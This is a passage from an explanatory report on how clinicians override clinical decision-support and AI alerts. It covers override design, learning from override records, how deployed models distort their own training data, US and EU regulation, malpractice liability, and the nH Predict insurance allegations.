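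The hospital's ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to withhold an alert it considered obviously useful from half of the clinicians. It approved the study with monthly checks for harm, then stopped the trial early after the checks found four patients whose treatment had been delayed or omitted. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Another went without warfarin for one day, and a fourth for three days. The alert had fired for only 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected.

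The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The team did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so nobody knows whether it did more good than harm. The trial showed that an alert can change prescribing dramatically while delaying treatment that some patients need, and that a hospital may not notice the delays unless it looks for them. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said that hard stops should be used "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. He gave the example of a prescription of isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

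### Matching effort to harm, certainty and urgency

Extra effort discourages some mistaken overrides, but it also blocks or delays some justified ones. Let *w* be the share of attempted overrides that are mistaken. Suppose an extra step stops a share *s* of the mistaken overrides and obstructs a share *r* of the justified ones. Let *L* be the harm avoided each time it stops a mistake, *D* the harm done each time it obstructs a justified override, and *K* the cost in staff time per attempt. The step is worthwhile when

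*w* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *w*) × *r* × *D* + *K*.

In this formula, *L* is the harm at stake, *w* the certainty that an override would be wrong, and *D* the urgency. In the invented examples below, adding a second approval would stop 80% of mistaken overrides, obstruct 40% of justified ones and take 0.2 units of staff time.

| Type of override | *w* | *L* | *D* | Harm avoided | Harm and time added |
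|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always mistaken, dangerous | 90% | 10 | 10 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Often justified, dangerous, can wait | 30% | 10 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Often justified, dangerous, urgent | 30% | 10 | 10 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Nearly always mistaken, trivial | 90% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Requiring a second approval makes sense only in the first two rows. An override should therefore require more effort when a mistake would do more harm or is more certain, and less when the extra step could delay urgent treatment. Danger alone does not justify a hard stop, as the third row shows. If a decision is both dangerous and urgent, the override can take effect at once and a colleague can check it soon afterwards.

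Hospitals rarely know all these quantities. They can estimate *w* by reviewing past overrides, as the previous section described, but they can measure *s* and *r* only by trying the step and recording both. A good design raises *s* without raising *r*, for instance by letting clinicians with a common, legitimate reason for overriding complete the step quickly.

### Recording a reason

Requiring a reason for an override is meant to make clinicians think and to tell reviewers why they disagreed with the alert. A fixed list of reasons that serves every alert in the hospital often does neither. Its options have to be broad, and one such as "benefit outweighs risk" fits almost any case and explains little. Physicians also have no incentive to spend time reading the whole list and choosing carefully.

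Powers and colleagues describe how clinicians respond to fields they see as obstacles. In one study, physicians took the fastest route through a mandatory pain assessment, even when this made their notes inaccurate or contradictory. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. When a cancer clinic's note template required the purpose of chemotherapy, users avoided the template and recorded the purpose no more often than before.

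A short list written for one alert can do better, because each option can name a specific clinical situation, but it helps only if clinicians can see the options. The Philadelphia alert had one such option, the prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Clinicians chose it for just seven alerts, so there is little sign that they misused it to get past the alert. But the alert text that Strom and Schinnar quote mentions only the call to the pharmacy, and one of the four affected patients needed the antibiotic preventively.

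Clinicians are also more likely to answer honestly if choosing the right option saves them work. For a sepsis alert, choosing "comfort care only" could silence further alerts for that patient, and choosing "measurement is wrong" could open the faulty reading for correction. The TREWS interviews support this indirectly. One physician was irritated that the hospital's previous alert kept prompting staff to order a lactate test even after they had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

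Modi notes that some clinicians have to explain themselves more when they reject AI advice than when they follow it, which can make compliance seem safer than using their own judgement. A hospital could remove this imbalance by requiring a reason for accepting as well. This would interrupt automatic acceptance and help reviewers distinguish physicians who agree with the advice from those who accept it without thinking. It would also double the paperwork and probably produce the same meaningless entries. For consequential advice, a reasonable compromise seems to be letting physicians select a reason with one tap whether they accept or reject, with options for acceptance such as "agree after examining the patient" and "treating as a precaution". For minor advice, physicians should not have to give a reason for either choice.

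### After the override

Colleagues who act on the same alert need to know that someone has rejected it. Otherwise a nurse may start the sepsis protocol after the physician has ruled out sepsis, or the next shift may repeat the assessment. When the rejected alert concerns a risky drug order, a pharmacist is the natural person to tell. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes a randomised trial of whether, how and when to bring specialist pharmacists into such decisions.

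Reviewers of overrides should include someone with the power to change the alert, because the alert itself may be at fault. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts about blood thinners, 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because of incomplete data. The team also found and fixed two errors in how the alerts worked. If the clinician's manager is the only reviewer, staff may see the review as surveillance and stop overriding alerts.

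A decision to override or accept an alert must be easy to undo. The Philadelphia alert told prescribers to discontinue one drug before the computer would process the other, and two patients then went without warfarin for a day or more. A reminder the next morning to reconsider the stopped drug might have shortened those gaps.

When a tool fails to alert, a clinician who disagrees has no alert window in which to record it. TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, so it missed nearly one in five. Hwang (2024), in the nurses' union magazine, quotes a nurse who had sent patients to intensive care without the hospital's sepsis warning going off. If the rapid-response team or standard sepsis orders are available only after an alert, a missed alert blocks treatment. Any clinician should be able to start the same response without an alert or a justification. An optional "tool did not alert" button would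 let the hospital count these cases.

The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* (2026) treats overriding as one part of a larger system. The draft distinguishes four "loops" that need people with relevant expertise: designing the tool, using it with patients, approving its deployment, and monitoring and updating it. It argues that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because the clinician has limited information during a visit. It also argues that greater potential harm calls for more human oversight, but it does not specify how much effort an override should take. "More oversight" could mean requiring a second signature before a nurse may refuse an alert, or giving the nurse more freedom to refuse it, and in Hart's case these would have had opposite effects.

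### Two worked specifications

The table applies these choices to the hypothetical sepsis alert, which recommends antibiotics, and to a low-risk tool that suggests offering a patient a flu vaccine.

| Decision | Sepsis alert | Vaccine suggestion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may override | Prescriber; a nurse may hold treatment and must call at once | Any clinician at the visit | Judgement, informed by reported cases |
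| When the tool asks | Once staff can check a sign at the bedside | When the clinician opens the visit | Interviews for sepsis; judgement for vaccine |
| Effort | Soft stop: confirm, dismiss or pause | Passive display | Trial evidence of delays from a hard stop; otherwise judgement |
| Reason | One tap from a short list, for confirming or dismissing | None | Studies of workarounds; the lists are judgement |
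| Who is told | The patient's nurse and the next shift | Nobody | Judgement |
| Who reviews | A rapid-response nurse within an hour if the score is very high; a weekly sample by clinicians and developers | A monthly count by the clinic | Pilot trial supports monitoring; timing is judgement |
| Reversal | One click; the alert returns if organ function worsens | The suggestion returns at the next visit | Studies of repeated alerts; the triggers are judgement |

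The sepsis alert has no hard stop, although a missed case can be fatal. Most sepsis alerts are false, so many overrides will be justified, and the treatment could harm some patients. The quick second check is meant to catch mistaken overrides.

The physician would examine the 60-year-old man with a fast pulse and slight fever after surgery, tap "dismiss" on the alert and choose "another cause explains the signs". His nurse would see the decision and keep measuring his pulse and temperature. If his kidney function then worsened, the alert would reappear, showing the new result beside the earlier reason. The physician could then order antibiotics without first explaining the change of mind.

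## What a system can learn from being overridden

Developers can use records of overrides to retrain a tool as well as to audit it. When the physician dismissed the sepsis alert for the 60-year-old man after surgery, the hospital stored the advice, the reason for rejecting it and the later kidney result. A system trained on thousands of such records might learn to avoid its past mistakes, but it could also learn the physicians' mistakes.

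Singh and colleagues argue against trying to minimise overrides. In April 2026 they proposed treating each one as a statement of the physician's preference. They borrow from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare a language model's answers. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences, then use its scores to guide the language model's training.

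An override resembles such a comparison because the clinician has chosen one action over another, but it can contain more information. The clinician may choose an action that wasn't among the system's options, and the hospital can later see how the patient fared. If a clinician accepts a drug but halves the dose, the change suggests the drug was right but the dose was too high.

### Five types of override

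Singh and colleagues sort overrides by their cause, because each cause needs a different correction. Their main example is advice to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission in heart failure by about 26%.

| Type | Why the clinician rejects the drug | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The patient has said something that is not in the chart | The patient information the system uses |
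| Clinical judgement | The clinician has the same information but weighs it differently | The reward model |
| Workflow | The visit is too short to explain the drug | Nothing in the model; developers leave the case out of training |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's information about local rules |
| Capability | The clinician has never started this drug and refers the patient instead | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and the help on offer |

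Only the second type is direct evidence that the recommendation was wrong. A tool that learned equally from all five types could stop recommending a good drug because physicians had overridden it when appointments were too short.

### How much each override counts

The proposal gives more weight to clinicians who are skilled in the relevant area. The probability that a clinician prefers action *a*′ to recommendation *r* is

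P(*a*′ preferred to *r*) = σ(β(κ) × [*R*(*s*, *a*′, *c*) − *R*(*s*, *r*, *c*)]), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

- *s* is the patient's recorded condition, and *c* is the organisation's circumstances, chiefly the contract under which it is paid.
- *R* is the value of an action for that patient under that contract. Training has to estimate it.
- κ is the clinician's skill in one area of medicine, from 0 to 1. It can change over time.
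- β(κ) measures how closely the clinician's choices follow the difference in value. β₀ is its level for someone with no skill, and β₁ is the amount that full skill adds.
- σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. If the two actions are equally valuable, the probability is 0.5.

Suppose *a*′ is better than *r* by 1, β₀ is 0.5 and β₁ is 3. A clinician with κ = 1 has a β of 3.5 and prefers *a*′ with probability 0.97, while a clinician with κ = 0 has a β of 0.5 and prefers it with probability 0.62. During training, the program infers the values from the choices, so an override by the skilled clinician is much stronger evidence that *a*′ is better.

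The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system stops giving correct advice because many clinicians lack the skill to follow it. In their example, 35 of 50 primary care physicians reject the heart drug because they are unsure how to start it. A system that counts all physicians equally learns to recommend referral instead of the drug.

The weights can reverse that conclusion, but only if the skill estimates are accurate. When all 50 face the same choice, the fitted model favours the action whose supporters have the larger total β. With the values above and a skill κ of 0.2 for each of the 35, their total is 35 × 1.1 = 38.5. If the other 15 each have a κ of 1, their total is 52.5 and the system keeps recommending the drug. If the system estimates their κ at only 0.6, their total is 34.5 and it stops recommending the drug.

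The formula also represents inexperience as random error. It gives even the least skilled clinician a better than even chance of accepting the drug if the drug is better, so it can't explain why 35 of 50 would reject it. In the example, the inexperienced clinicians all err towards referral, and enough of them will outvote the experts even if each has a low weight. The proposal also reduces the weight of overrides it classifies as capability overrides, which would help if the classification were reliable.

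### Problems with the proposal

The method is still untested, and Singh and colleagues discuss many of its weaknesses themselves.

Clinicians don't usually say which type of override they are making, so software has to infer it from what they did instead, their earlier overrides, their colleagues' choices and any reason they selected. A nurse practitioner who always refers patients for the heart drug may lack confidence or may work in a clinic that can't arrange the follow-up blood tests, and the log could look the same in both cases.

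Skill is just as hard to infer. The system gives each clinician a κ, which is higher when the current reward model predicts their choices better. It then refits the reward model, giving more weight to clinicians with a high κ, and repeats the two steps. The skill estimate is therefore close to a measure of agreement with the system. A cardiologist who correctly rejects a flawed recommendation could look unskilled, and her overrides would then count for less. The clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations could look skilled because her choices are easy to predict.

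Patients' outcomes are supposed to correct such errors. Developers would reject a reward model if the actions it scores highly are associated with worse outcomes in held-back records. But physicians may refer their sickest patients, who then do worse even if referral was right. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers need causal methods to separate the effect of referral from that of illness, but don't develop them. Outcomes also arrive late. For the first four to eight weeks the system weights all physicians equally, so when they accept its recommendations out of habit, it counts that as approval.

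The weighting would also reinforce any bad habits that experienced clinicians share. If, for no medical reason, they offer a treatment less often to patients from a minority group, the system may learn to do the same. The proposal has no fairness constraint yet.

Including the payment contract in *R* is more troubling. Singh and colleagues note that a clinic paid for each visit earns money from a referral, while one paid for results has a reason to start the drug at once. They favour contracts that pay when a patient reaches a target, such as a blood pressure level, and argue that these bring the clinic's interests closer to the patient's. That may often be true, but a frail patient might gain little from reaching the target. A single number that combines the patient's benefit with the clinic's income has the same problem as the cost label, and a physician reading the advice can't tell whether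 the benefit or the income produced it. Developers could estimate the two separately and show the physician only advice based on the patient's benefit.

Once the system stops making a recommendation, that recommendation is especially hard to recover, because nobody can accept or override advice that never appears. Override rates would fall, so the system would seem to be improving. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing some suppressed recommendations and comparing the system's advice with guidelines.

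For now, the five types are probably more useful to human reviewers than to a training program. If a reviewer finds that inexperienced staff make most of the rejections of a drug, the reviewer can keep the recommendation and add a dosing schedule and the relevant blood results to the screen.

### How a tool changes its own training data

Even if developers never train on overrides, a tool can distort the records used to train its next version, as in the earlier example of the scarce oxygen machines. A successful alert can also distort them. Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive with the same signs, and 40% would develop septic shock without early treatment, which halves the risk. The alert fires when the predicted risk is above 30%, the hospital gives early treatment only when the alert fires, and the developers retrain the model each year on the previous year's patients.

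| Year | Predicted risk | Alert and early treatment | Patients who develop shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |

Because the alert succeeds in the first year, these patients appear to be at low risk in the records, so the retrained model does not flag them in the second. Pooling several years of records would make the model's predictions vary less from year to year, but they would still underestimate the risk these patients would face without an alert.

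Repeated updates can also settle on a misleading risk score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If physicians treat in proportion to the score, the score might settle at 30%. The patient then receives milder treatment, which leaves a 30% risk, so the prediction looks perfectly calibrated.

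Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), used 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate how clinicians' responses to a model's warnings affect later retraining. They changed some recorded outcomes as if clinicians had acted on the warnings and prevented the harm. A model that predicted death, with its threshold set to detect 90% of deaths, lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining.

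In the study's 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one update, even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. This raised false alarms from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of patients correctly predicted to be at low risk, which may account for some of the decline.

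One tool can also damage another's training data. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths it would have caused. In a simulation by Vaid and colleagues, a new model for predicting death had 8% to 15% lower specificity if it was trained after a kidney-injury model had been in use. A hospital that checks only the tool it is updating would miss this cause of the drop.

False alarms can corrupt the records in the opposite direction. When a clinician believes a false prediction of death and gives only palliative care, the patient's death becomes a training label for the next version of the model. Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated such self-fulfilling predictions in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), using 31,269 intensive care stays from Boston. They initially set the threshold so that the model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors.

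When clinicians always believed the model, that share kept rising with each update. The area under the curve stayed stable because the scores of survivors and non-survivors rose together, which left their ranking almost unchanged. Resetting the threshold after each update didn't solve the problem, because the team had to do it using the corrupted records. A model trained on the first two years of data and never updated outperformed one retrained on corrupted records, but did much worse than one retrained on clean records.

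The false alarms increased more slowly when clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement. Overriding a wrong prediction protects later patients as well as the current one, because it keeps a false label out of the records. Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst case, and few real false alarms end in death. A false sepsis alert does less dramatic damage when it prompts the orders that its label counts as sepsis, so the patient is wrongly recorded as having it.

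Evidence from deployed tools is scarcer. The effects may become visible only after long use, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that family doctors could already see one version of Scotland's national risk score, and possibly act on it, while developers prepared the next. This shows how the problem could arise in practice but not how large it is.

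A tool's predictions can also get worse if it is never updated. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared update schedules in a five-year simulation on real records. An unchanged model's area under the curve fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. Developers therefore need a way to retrain a tool without having it learn from its own effects.

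### Held-out patients

The most direct safeguard is to use the tool for most patients, withhold it from a randomly chosen group, and train the next version on that group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate this with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so physicians prescribe it to women with high scores. Women in the held-out group would receive the usual care without a score. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that random selection also makes the arrangement resemble a clinical trial of the tool.

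The held-out women lose whatever benefit the score provides. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be less ethical, because errors in the updated score then affect everybody. Under their simplifying assumptions, the total loss under the best arrangement grows no faster than *N*^(2/3) for a population of *N* patients. A population 1,000 times larger therefore has about 100 times the total loss, or a tenth of the loss per person. This favours a shared national held-out group over a separate one at each small hospital.

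Developers can't simply use patients whose physicians overrode the alert and withheld treatment. Physicians chose those patients, probably because they looked less ill than their scores suggested. A randomly chosen group avoids this bias, but its members still receive ordinary care, which can hide risk as it did for the asthma patients.

If the hospital had good evidence that sepsis alerts save lives, hiding every alert for a random group of patients would be hard to defend. The hospital could instead withhold alerts at random only for patients close to the threshold. By the threshold rule, the expected benefit and harm of acting are nearly equal for these patients, so they would lose little. However, the hospital would learn nothing about patients with much higher scores.

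### Logs, reviewers and checks before an update

Hospitals that can't keep a comparison group of patients treated without the tool can at least log each piece of advice, including the tool's version, the score, whether the clinician saw it, how the clinician responded and what treatment followed. Balcarcel and colleagues note that knowing how often clinicians followed the advice helps a hospital tell a failing tool from a successful one. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* warns that this is harder to judge when other tools or new standards of care prompt the same treatment.

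Developers can also use the log to decide which records to exclude from training. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the false labels. Vaid and colleagues found that removing patients whose care the tool had changed did not fully restore performance. Removing these patients also leaves fewer examples of serious illness to learn from. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging records that AI has influenced and pausing retraining when too many accumulate. It identifies no hospital that does this, and clinicians might regard the tags as surveillance.

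Expert reviewers can supply labels that depend less on the tool. They should examine a random sample of accepted, overridden and unflagged cases without seeing the tool's score, then use the recorded reasons to classify the overrides. Software can extend this work to more cases. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging tool's predictions. The language model can extract diagnoses incorrectly, and a report is not independent evidence if the radiologist saw the tool's prediction before writing it.

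Developers should find out why performance changed before they update a system. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends retraining only after such an investigation, with a named approver, a record of each version and a plan for restoring the old one. The hospital can then run the new version alongside the old one, without showing its advice to clinicians, and list the patients for whom the two versions differ. If the new sepsis alert no longer flags a group that the old one did, reviewers should check whether those patients recovered because the old alert had prompted treatment. If there is a held-out group, its outcomes can help answer that question. There is usually time for these checks, since monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly retraining in the paediatric study.

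## What law, liability and employers do to overriding

Regulators decide what a vendor must show physicians, and juries may later decide whether a physician should have followed the tool. Employers and insurers can have more influence than either, because they set the targets that staff must meet.

### The US test of independent review

In the United States, the FDA's power over advice software depends partly on whether a clinician can check the basis of the advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some of this software from regulation as a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The exemption, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has four conditions:

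- The software does not process medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the vendor does not intend anyone to rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

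To meet the last condition, the software must make it possible for clinicians to review the basis for its advice. The vendor does not have to show that clinicians do review it, or that they reject bad advice when they do.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance interpreting these conditions, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options usually did not meet them. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports similar leniency for certain prediction software. Under this enforcement discretion, the software still counts as a device, but the agency chooses not to apply the usual requirements.

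Time-critical use can still bring software under FDA oversight, as JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes. A physician with a few minutes to act has little time to check a recommendation, so an alert that calls for antibiotics within the hour is more likely to need FDA review than a tool that suggests a cholesterol drug at a routine visit.

Lawyers differ on how much the revision changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes no fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without seeking public comment. The statute has not changed, but more vendors may now show physicians only one answer, and a physician who disagrees with it has to think of the alternatives unaided.

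### Disclosure requirements that end in December 2026

A hospital that wants to check a tool also needs to know whose records it was trained on. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare payment programme. From January 2025, ONC required certified software that offered predictive tools to provide 31 "source attributes" for each tool, including its funding source, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The software also had to give users access to a plain-language version. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

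ONC is ending that requirement through *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5 that it published on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, the rule removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, and removed 14. It still ended the AI disclosures, which the American Hospital Association had asked it to keep.

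The agency's main reason was that most clinicians did not use the information. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) adds that the agency also considered compliance a burden on investment, and the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The essay argues that the disclosures mainly helped the people who buy and monitor tools for a hospital. This is a strong objection, since two-thirds of the hospitals in the survey by Chang and colleagues held a committee or task force accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a document can be useful to such a committee even if physicians rarely open it.

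The two US policies are also in tension. Congress exempted some software from FDA review because a clinician can check the basis of its advice, while ONC has dropped a disclosure requirement because clinicians seldom read what vendors disclosed. The policies don't strictly contradict each other, since a description of the training data is different from the reasons for one patient's recommendation. But a hospital may now have neither a regulator's assessment of a tool outside the FDA's remit nor a standard description of how the vendor built it.

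HTI-5 keeps a requirement that software collect users' feedback on "evidence-based" interventions, meaning alerts that follow fixed rules. The requirement doesn't cover predictive models, so a hospital that wants to study overrides of a sepsis model has to keep its own records.

Hospitals can still use their contracts to require developers to provide the 31 attributes, and to provide them again with each update. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) expects many of the removed requirements to be negotiated instead, and notes that ONC assumes developers will invest their savings rather than lower prices. A large hospital group can probably obtain such terms more easily than a rural hospital with one possible supplier. Small hospitals could take wording from the voluntary dataset documentation standards described earlier.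 ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, which it could propose before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

### The European right to disregard, override or reverse

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable the people assigned to oversee a system to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation.

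Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that role. This may matter more for overriding than the design requirement in Article 14. A sepsis alert with a working "dismiss" button could satisfy much of Article 14, but a hospital that forbade its nurses to press the button would have trouble claiming that they had authority.

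AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale, as with most diagnostic software. The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply to such devices from August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028.

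The duties could still change before then. In a separate reform of medical-device law, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move these devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Article 14 would then affect medical devices only as far as later device rules adopted it.

Neither article specifies how much time a clinician must have to review a recommendation. The Lahore trial of AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself.

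### Why a physician can be blamed either way

In a US malpractice case, the usual question is whether the physician acted as a reasonably careful physician would have in the same circumstances. Advice from software is one of those circumstances, but the physician still has a duty to use judgement.

| | The advice was wrong | The advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Physician followed it | "You should have noticed the error." | No harm from the decision |
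| Physician rejected it | No harm from the decision | "The computer warned you." |

Either accusation can succeed, because the jury knows how the patient fared, which the physician did not know when deciding. The alert log makes the second easier to prove, since it records when the warning appeared and that the physician dismissed it with a click. A recorded reason can help the physician if it shows a careful assessment, but it can also be evidence of a hasty one.

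Lawsuits also overrepresent harmful overrides. At hospital A in the earlier example, physicians rejected 665 wrong alerts and 80 right ones. The 665 patients have no reason to sue over those decisions, and most of the 285 who received needless antibiotics would have suffered too little harm to bring a case. The claims would come mainly from the 80 septic patients. A physician who only wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore accept more alerts, whether or not that was better for patients overall.

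Two experiments tested how potential jurors judge such decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of 2,000 US adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each read one of four scenarios, in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The physician's decision harmed the patient in every scenario.

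In one experiment, when the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, physicians gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care. The results suggest that jurors may regard an AI recommendation as some justification for departing from standard care, whereas many legal scholars had expected physicians to be safest if they always kept to it.

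In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had 1,334 participants read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
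| The AI also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

When a radiologist rejected a correct AI flag, the share of people siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little protection. Such software can therefore increase a radiologist's legal exposure even if it improves the readings.

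Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong, which tended to make them more lenient towards the radiologist. A hospital that knows its alert's positive predictive value could use the figure in court. If only 20% of a sepsis alert's warnings are correct, a jury may understand why a careful physician dismissed one.

Mock jurors in these experiments read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and both sides' lawyers, then deliberate together. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Bernstein and colleagues also tested only missed disease, so their results don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false flag and caused an unnecessary operation. But fear of liability can change physicians' behaviour even if they misjudge the risk, and may have done so in the pulmonary embolism study.

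### nH Predict and performance targets

An employer can leave staff free to override a tool and still penalise them for doing it. The best-known allegations of this involve nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, became part of UnitedHealth Group in 2020. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits, and it saves money when patients leave nursing homes sooner.

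Citing internal documents and former employees, Ross and Herman (2023) reported in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* that managers told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and later within 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

Such a target would leave little room for overrides. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients with an average predicted stay of 17 days, or 340 days in total. If the target applies to the total, a 1% margin allows 3.4 extra days for all 20 patients together. If one patient falls and needs five more days, the case manager must either miss the target or shorten someone else's stay. The case manager can override any single prediction, but not often enough to correct a tool that systematically underestimates stays.

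In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the nH Predict tool in place of physicians' judgement and that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases, so the 90% can't be taken as the error rate for all patients. Still, so many reversals would be a reason to examine the other denials. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that the company does not use it to make coverage decisions.

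In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them. He allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, partly because the plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He did not decide whether the company had broken that promise.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. This doesn't prove that the nH Predict algorithm caused the rise, or that the additional refusals were wrong. In February 2024, Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions, but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

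### What a formal right to override can protect

To correct a wrong recommendation, a clinician needs time to check it, enough information to recognise the error, and the willingness to reject it. Suppose clinicians have time to check 60% of wrong recommendations, recognise the error in half of those, and reject 70% of the ones they recognise as wrong. They would correct 21% of all wrong recommendations (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7).

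| Change | Wrong recommendations corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Clinicians always act on errors they recognise | 30% |
| They have time to check every recommendation | 35% |
| They recognise 90% of the errors they check | 38% |

A legal right to override mainly makes clinicians more willing to act on errors they notice. In this example, which uses invented numbers, clinicians would still miss 70% of the errors even if the right removed all fear of punishment. The right also does not help a patient whose clinician never sees the recommendation, or learns of it only after the insurer has stopped paying.

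Such a right is still useful. The proposed Right to Override Act, for example, could protect nurses who refuse to follow an alert, as Hart did. The families could go to court to enforce the promise of human decisions in UnitedHealth's plan documents. But a lawsuit takes years, and the two patients named in the original complaint had died before it was filed.

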